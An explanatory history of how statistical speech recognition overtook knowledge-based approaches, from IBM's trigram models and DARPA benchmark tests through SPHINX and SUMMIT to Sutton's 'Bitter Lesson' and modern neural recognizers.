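For its first task, IBM used an artificial language called the New Raleigh grammar. Each sentence came from a random path through a network, with words chosen at random along the way, so the researchers knew its probability, P(W), exactly. The sentences were grammatical nonsense, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Native speakers read them aloud in a soundproof room. A program then replaced each hundredth of a second of speech with one of 200 symbols, so a three-second sentence became a string of 300. The symbols came from vector quantization, a technique that sorted the sounds in a training sample into 200 groups, rather than from phoneticians.

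IBM also introduced perplexity as a measure of a task's difficulty. Perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H is the average uncertainty about the next word, in bits. If four words can come next, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, H is 1.75 and the perplexity is about 3.4. The branching factor used in the ARPA project would be 4, because it doesn't account for some words being more likely than others. The New Raleigh grammar had a perplexity of about 7.

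In about 1978 the group turned to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The new system, named Tangora after a champion typist, ran in essentially real time by 1984. Speakers had to pause between words, and IBM trained a separate acoustic model for each person. Tangora therefore avoided fluent speech and unfamiliar voices, two of the problems that troubled template matching. The wording, which no artificial grammar restricted, was the harder part of the task.

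Nobody could calculate P(W) exactly for office letters. The linguist Stanley Petrick, on loan to the group, offered to "just make a little grammar" but never did. At the suggestion of the computer designer John Cocke, the group predicted each word from the two before it. A sequence of three words is a trigram, and the obvious estimate comes from counting trigrams in a large body of text:

f(w₃|w₁, w₂) = C(w₁, w₂, w₃) / C(w₁, w₂)

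Here C is the number of times a sequence occurs. But 5,000 words can form 125 billion trigrams, and most of them will never appear in the text. The formula gives these a probability of zero, so the recognizer would be certain to make a mistake whenever someone said one. IBM's first remedy was to mix in estimates based on shorter sequences:

P(w₃|w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃|w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃|w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

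The weights λ add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and "send the invoice" never occurs in the text. If "invoice" follows "the" 0.2 percent of the time and makes up 0.05 percent of all words, its probability after "send the" is 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00065. That is small, but the recognizer can still choose "invoice" if the speech is clear. Such adjustments are called smoothing.

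The choice of language model strongly affects accuracy. *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* later compared several language models and found that the word error rate rose steadily as the next word became harder to predict.

The recognizer still had to find the best sentence. Five words from a vocabulary of 5,000 can form about 3 × 10¹⁸ sequences, far too many to score one by one. Tangora used a form of the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps only the most probable path into each state at each moment. This requires much less computation but can change the answer. In the example above, the best single paths give 0.4 × 0.144 = 0.058 for "pea" and 0.6 × 0.092 = 0.055 for "bee", so the recognizer would choose "pea" instead. Jelinek acknowledged that the method was not optimal, though Paul reports that its results are usually similar to the full sum's. Bahl later developed an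 alternative that used a quick, rough comparison with the sound to select words to examine in detail.

### The remark about linguists

Jelinek is famous for saying that every time he fired a linguist, his recognizer got better, but the exact words and date are uncertain. Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* gives two accounts. According to a textbook by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin, Jelinek remembered saying "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up" at a workshop in Wayne, Pennsylvania, in December 1988, and added that the remark was not in the published proceedings. The speech researcher Roger Moore recalled the wording as "Every time we fire a phonetician/linguist" and dated it to a 1985 workshop.

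Jelinek's 2009 speech fits the milder version. IBM had lent his group three linguists, who returned to their own department at about the time he hired the speech researchers James Baker and his wife Janet. James Baker was already at IBM when he finished his thesis in April 1975, so the linguists probably left at least ten years before either workshop. If recognition did improve then, the arrival of two speech recognition experts explains it at least as well as the linguists' departure.

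Jelinek later tried to correct the impression that he disliked linguists, and in 2004 he gave a talk titled "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists." He and his group were sure that a grammatical language model would beat trigrams, and in 1987 they paid the University of Lancaster to mark the structure of many English sentences so that a program could learn from them. They wanted intelligent native speakers rather than linguists to do the marking, because they cared more about quantity than precision and expected the mistakes to cancel out.

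### The phonetics that remained

IBM's recognizers still relied on phonetic knowledge. A pronunciation dictionary listed each word as a string of phones, units that roughly correspond to phonemes, and the program joined the models of these phones into a model of the word. Recordings of "packing" could therefore improve the model of /p/ used to recognize "pea". Adding a word to the vocabulary required a dictionary entry and an estimate of how often people use the word, but no new templates.

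Programs built on acoustic-phonetic rules had identified 60 to 70 percent of phonemes on average, but Schwartz and colleagues at BBN estimated that a good speech-understanding system needed at least 80 percent. They thought the main weakness of rules was that an early mistake could make later decisions meaningless. An HMM keeps the alternatives open and scores them all. However, they thought rules were better at using clues that extend over a whole phoneme, and they wanted to add such clues to their HMM. They drew on their experience of reading spectra to decide which clues to measure, but the training program, not an expert, would set the numbers. Paul later described the same division of labour, in which people choose the form of the model from what they know about speech and the program estimates its parameters from data.

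Phonetic knowledge mattered most in dealing with coarticulation, the way neighboring sounds change how a phoneme is pronounced. A single model for /t/ has to cover the different sounds of /t/ in "tea", "too" and "stop". BBN considered using whole syllables as units, but English has about 10,000 of them, too many to collect good statistics on each. Schwartz and colleagues instead gave each phoneme different models, called triphones, according to the sounds on either side. In "table", for example, the second phone is modeled as "the vowel of 'day' between /t/ and /b/". Jelinek credits IBM with introducing triphones but gives no date. BBN was describing them by December 1983.

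Modeling triphones led to the same shortage of data that IBM had faced with word sequences. About 50 phones can form 125,000 triphones, far more than anyone could train separately. IBM used decision trees to group contexts that affect a phone in similar ways, so that each group could share a model. A tree might split the contexts first by whether the preceding sound is a nasal, and then by whether the following sound is a vowel made at the front of the mouth.

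## The DARPA tests and the explanations for the statistical win

In the mid-1980s DARPA funded both kinds of recognizer. According to the proceedings of a DARPA workshop in February 1986, the programme's manager, Allen Sears, told the research groups to use whatever worked, regardless of who invented it. Jelinek, who attended as an outside reviewer, warned that researchers find it hard to adopt other people's methods. A year later the groups began testing their recognizers on the same recordings.

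### How the tests worked

For the Resource Management task, BBN wrote about 2,800 sentences with a vocabulary of 991 words, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. The laboratories received part of the recordings for training. The National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, chose test sentences from the rest.

The test had two versions. In the speaker-dependent version, a laboratory could train its recognizer on 600 sentences from each person in the test. In the speaker-independent version, the recognizer had to recognize speech from people who were not in its training data. The standard training set for this version in 1988 contained 40 sentences from each of 72 people.

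Pallett (1987) explains in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* that each laboratory in the first round could choose its own grammar and scoring program. Some had fitted their grammars to the whole collection of sentences, including the test sentences. Visitors also read sentences to the machines in person, and a machine typically processed three to five sentences in half an hour.

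*Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1988) describes stricter rules. Everyone now used the same scoring program and reported results under the same two conditions. One was a word-pair grammar, which lists the words that may follow each word and has a perplexity of about 60. The other was no grammar, so any of the 991 words could come next.

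Suppose a speaker reads "how many ships are in the Persian Gulf" and the recognizer returns "home any ships in the Persian Gulf now". The scoring program lines up the two sentences and finds two substitutions ("home any" for "how many"), one deletion ("are") and one insertion ("now"). That makes four errors in eight spoken words, a word error rate of 50 percent. Scoring only the five correct words out of eight would give 62.5 percent, but would ignore the extra word at the end. Many papers instead give word accuracy, which is 100 percent minus the word error rate.

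The scoring was less reliable for very poor results, because the program could line up wrong words in a way that hid some errors. In one simulation that Pallett describes, the true deletion rate was 27 percent, but the program calculated 0.2 percent. When the simulated recognizer got 96 percent of words right, the scores were almost exact.

DARPA also supported a collection of recordings for studying individual sounds, called TIMIT after Texas Instruments and MIT. It contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. Zue reports in the 1989 project summary *Acoustic-Phonetics Based Speech Recognition* that MIT had transcribed all 6,300 sentences. The transcriptions mark where each sound begins and ends, so researchers could use them to train or check a sound classifier.

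### Two recognizers at Carnegie Mellon

Ron Cole's group at Carnegie Mellon tried to build a recognizer from the kind of knowledge spectrogram readers use. *Status of the C-MU Phonetic Classification System* (Cole, Phillips and colleagues, 1986) describes four modules, which looked for stops, fricatives, closures and voiced sounds. Hand-written rules located the sounds. To classify them, the researchers made a picture of each example, sorted the pictures into piles by appearance, and worked out which features distinguished the piles. They used a graphics program to draw boundaries between the categories on plots of the measurements. When the system made a mistake, they went back to the pictures.

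On 100 new sentences, the modules located at least 96 percent of their target sounds, but classifying them was much harder. The first choice of label was right for 95 percent of closures but only 54 percent of stops, 51 percent of fricatives and 56 percent of voiced sounds. Cole and colleagues thought classification would have to improve by at least 15 to 20 percent to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

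A member of the team who was given the same candidate sounds from the program and a list of 243 words identified 98 of 100 words correctly. The output therefore contained a lot of usable information, but this person also knew what kinds of sentences to expect.

Rudnicky, Li and Baumeister (1987), in *The lexical access component of the CMU continuous speech recognition system*, measured how much the automatic labels reduced the system's accuracy. Their program matched strings of sounds against a 324-word vocabulary. It ranked the correct word first 60 percent of the time when human spectrogram readers labeled the sounds, but only 32 percent of the time with automatic labels. Better labels would have helped, but the program still often ranked the wrong word first even with expert labels.

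In the spring of 1987 Carnegie Mellon tested a recognizer called ANGEL on the Resource Management task. ANGEL probably used the modules from Cole's group. But the university was also developing SPHINX, a speaker-independent recognizer based on hidden Markov models, and SPHINX was the one it continued to develop. In his 1989 summary, *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, Reddy mentions the knowledge-engineering work only as something the group had explored. The plans for better recognition were all to improve SPHINX.

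*Recent Progress in the SPHINX Speech Recognition System* (Lee, Hon and Hwang, 1989) shows what each addition to SPHINX contributed. The table gives the paper's word error rates on 150 sentences from the 1987 tests. Each row includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Version of SPHINX | No grammar | Word-pair grammar |
|---|---|---|
| One set of sound symbols | 74.2% | 41.9% |
| Three sets of symbols | 54.7% | 15.6% |
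| Word durations | 50.4% | 16.2% |
| Separate models for short function words | 43.0% | 12.1% |
| Models for phrases such as "of the" | 40.8% | 11.6% |
| Generalized triphones | 27.2% | 5.8% |
| Triphones across word boundaries | 22.1% | 4.5% |
| Corrective training | 18.1% | 3.8% |

The first version described each hundredth of a second with one of 256 symbols for its spectrum. The second added a symbol for how the spectrum was changing and another for the energy and its change. These two additions more than halved the error with the word-pair grammar.

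Generalized triphones halved the error rate again. Like BBN and IBM, SPHINX's designers had too little speech to train a model for every context, so they had a program merge the contexts in which a phone sounded most alike. The task had 7,057 triphones, including those that cross word boundaries, and the program merged them into 1,000 models. Corrective training, a method from IBM, then adjusted the models to favour the right words over the mistakes SPHINX made on its training speech.

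### Zue's trained recognizer

Zue's group had also moved away from if-then rules. In *The MIT SUMMIT Speech Recognition System* (1989), Zue, Glass and colleagues contrast their recognizer with earlier efforts that used "heuristic rules whose development requires intense knowledge engineering". SUMMIT's design still relied on knowledge of phonetics. It processed the sound with a model of the ear and looked for acoustic landmarks, the points where one sound changes to another, but it learned many of its settings from recordings.

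For example, to distinguish front vowels from back vowels, the researchers suggested using the spectrum's centre of gravity, the average frequency weighted by energy, within a band whose limits they left open. A program tried every combination of limits on a large set of training examples and kept the pair that separated the vowels best. The resulting measurement closely followed F2, which phoneticians already knew to be important for this distinction. Zue and Lamel, by contrast, had set the limits in their rules for stops by eye.

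SUMMIT then used statistical classifiers to turn the measurements into probabilities for 38 sound labels. With 45 unfamiliar speakers, its first choice was right about 70 percent of the time, and the correct label was among its first three over 90 percent of the time. The program also learned which pronunciations to prefer, by raising the score of any pronunciation that the recognizer often failed to use when it should have.

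In 1991 Zue argued that speech recognition researchers had been unable to use the great advances in phonetics, mainly because they lacked a unifying computational framework for that knowledge. Hidden Markov models had given the statistical groups such a framework, and SUMMIT was an attempt to build a different one.

### Comparing the scores

All the results in the next table are for the speaker-independent test of February 1989. The 1990 results come from *DARPA Resource Management Benchmark Test Results June 1990* (Pallett, Fiscus and Garofolo, 1990). BYBLOS, BBN's recognizer, was also based on hidden Markov models.

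| System | Reported | Training speakers | Word-pair grammar | No grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMMIT | early 1989 | 72 | 13.6% | 53.8% |
| SPHINX | early 1989 | 105 | 6.1% | 23.6% |
| BYBLOS | June 1990 | 109 | 6.5% | not given |
| SPHINX | June 1990 | 109 | 4.6% | not given |

SPHINX made fewer than half as many errors as SUMMIT in early 1989. Both recognizers learned from data, so this was not a test of statistics against hand-written rules. SPHINX also had the advantages of training speech from 33 more people and designers who had worked on the task for longer. Zue's group had spent only three months adapting SUMMIT to it.

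The biggest difference was probably context. SUMMIT had 75 phoneme models and took no explicit account of neighbouring sounds. On the 1987 test sentences, its error rates were 12.8 percent with the word-pair grammar and 57.7 percent without a grammar. The version of SPHINX with three sets of symbols didn't model context either, and its error rates were 15.6 and 54.7 percent. The two approaches were therefore about level until SPHINX gained its models of coarticulation. These results don't show how SUMMIT would have done with similar models, which Zue's group planned to add.

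BBN reported that BYBLOS had achieved the highest accuracy to date on the government's tests, but the system is hard to place in the early rankings because BBN's first-round entry was speaker-dependent, which is a considerable advantage. The June 1990 test included both speaker-dependent and speaker-independent systems on the same 480 sentences. With the word-pair grammar, BBN's error rate was 3.1 percent after training on 600 sentences from each speaker, and SPHINX's was 4.3 percent with no training speech from those speakers. Without a grammar, SPHINX's error rate was 19.9 percent.

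### Why the statistical recognizers led

Trainable parameters, the usual explanation for the statistical systems' win, were clearly important but can't be sufficient. The first version of SPHINX was a trained hidden Markov model with a 41.9 percent error rate, over three times SUMMIT's on the same sentences. It needed better measurements and more detailed models.

People chose most of those improvements, in keeping with the division of labour that Paul described. They knew, for example, that speakers slur words like "the". Training let them use such knowledge without writing down its consequences. A researcher could specify that context matters and have the program estimate 1,000 separate models. Cole's group, by contrast, had to study the pictures and find the features, as Lamel had for her rules. Lee, Hon and Hwang themselves credited "knowledge-guided detailed models" along with plentiful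 data and a powerful learning method.

Lee, Rabiner and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories gave a similar list in 1989, attributing the high accuracy of the best systems to hidden Markov models, context-dependent units, models of how sounds vary between words, and corrective training. The second and third of these deal with coarticulation.

There is also good evidence that postponing decisions helped. Rudnicky and colleagues found that their program could lose one or more words if it missed a syllable boundary. When they replaced each automatic label with several labels it was often confused with, the share of correct first choices on a 708-word task rose from 32 to 42 percent, though the program had to search two and a half times as many states.

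The same thing happened inside SPHINX. The original version assigned each frame of speech to a single symbol. *Improved Hidden Markov Modeling for Speaker-Independent Continuous Speech Recognition* (Huang, Alleva and colleagues, 1990) reports that letting a frame belong partly to several symbols reduced the error rate from 6.9 to 6.0 percent.

This explanation fits Cole's system better than it fits SUMMIT. SUMMIT looked for boundaries early, but it kept several ways of dividing up the speech and chose among them later. On 500 TIMIT sentences, the best available division missed only about 3.5 percent of the boundaries.

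More training data lowered error rates substantially. In June 1990, increasing the training speech from 600 to 2,400 sentences per speaker cut BBN's error rate from 3.1 to 1.7 percent. The error rate of SRI International's speaker-independent recognizer fell from 6.5 to 4.8 percent when its training set grew from 3,990 to 11,190 sentences. More data also made more detailed models practical, since the best number of triphone models for SPHINX increased with the number of training speakers. But SUMMIT could learn from more data too, so data alone doesn't explain SPHINX's lead over it.

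Computing power is harder to test as an explanation for the statistical win, because none of these comparisons held the method fixed and varied the computer. Faster hardware did make the recognizers more practical. In 1988 Carnegie Mellon moved SPHINX to a machine built to speed up beam search, where it ran in real time.

Common scoring let researchers see quickly which ideas were worth copying, though it didn't inherently favour hidden Markov models. SPHINX used many of these ideas, including triphones from BBN and corrective training from IBM. Its designers also used TIMIT's phonetic labels to set the starting values of its models. Zue's group had transcribed those labels, so some of MIT's phonetic expertise went directly into the rival system.

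Researchers can also end up tuning their systems to a shared test. SPHINX's designers tried version after version on the same 150 sentences and got the error rate down to 3.8 percent, but it was 6.1 percent on the new sentences of February 1989. They reported the drop, and SPHINX was still well ahead of SUMMIT. By 1990 many differences between the leading systems were too small to matter. For example, BBN's best speaker-dependent system got 426 of the 480 sentences entirely right, and one from Lincoln Laboratory, a separate part of MIT, got 427.

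### The bitter lesson and the pendulum

Richard Sutton, a researcher in reinforcement learning, used speech recognition as an example in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, he wrote, but in the long run it hinders progress. Sutton found the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision.

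Sutton's history of speech recognition is too simple. He says statistical methods based on hidden Markov models won a DARPA competition in the 1970s, but the winner, Harpy, relied on hand-written rules and used no transition probabilities. Statistical systems took the lead in the tests of the 1980s, and SPHINX still depended on people's knowledge of phonetics. Sutton's argument is about the long run, though, and later recognizers support it better than SPHINX does.

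Kenneth Church, a computational linguist who had helped bring statistical methods back into the study of language, had already argued for caution in "A Pendulum Swung Too Far" (2011). He thought the field swung between data-driven and theory-driven work about every twenty years. In his view, the researchers of the 1990s had sensibly gone after the easy gains, but they had stopped teaching students the old objections to their methods. One was Noam Chomsky's point that a model that uses only the previous few words cannot capture grammatical connections between distant words. Church expected the next generation to run into such limits once the easy gains were gone.

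The two disagree mainly about what to do when a simple method reaches its limit. Church was right that trigrams can't connect the subject of a long sentence to a verb ten words later. But neural networks trained on far more text overcame this limit without linguists having to write the missing grammar. Sutton's prediction has done better on this point, although researchers still had to recognize the limit and design a network that could get past it.

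### People and present-day recognizers

Zue and colleagues had one person listen to the February 1989 test sentences, and this listener got about 99.9 percent of the words right. SPHINX's best error rate on those sentences was 4.6 percent, more than forty times the listener's. In "Speech Recognition by Machines and Humans" (1997), Richard Lippmann of Lincoln Laboratory compared people and machines on several collections of speech. Even on clear, read speech in quiet conditions, machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people. Noise and spontaneous conversation widened the gap.

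Lippmann noted that people can also recognize nonsense syllables and nonsense sentences, where grammar and meaning offer little help. He concluded that better modelling of the sounds themselves was one of the main things machines needed. Zue had made a similar argument in the 1970s, but Lippmann's remedy didn't require anyone to write rules.

Neural networks have since taken over most of what SPHINX did with separate phone models, a pronunciation dictionary and a grammar. Fan and colleagues' language model, which reads spectrograms, reached its 7.1 percent error rate on speech much less restricted than that in the Resource Management task, without relying on a 991-word vocabulary or a word-pair grammar.

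Such systems retain little explicit phonetics. Many, including OpenAI's Whisper (2022), produce text directly, without a list of phonemes or a pronunciation dictionary. But Whisper's input is still a spectrogram, and its frequencies follow the mel scale, which comes from experiments on how people hear pitch. SPHINX also used the mel scale.
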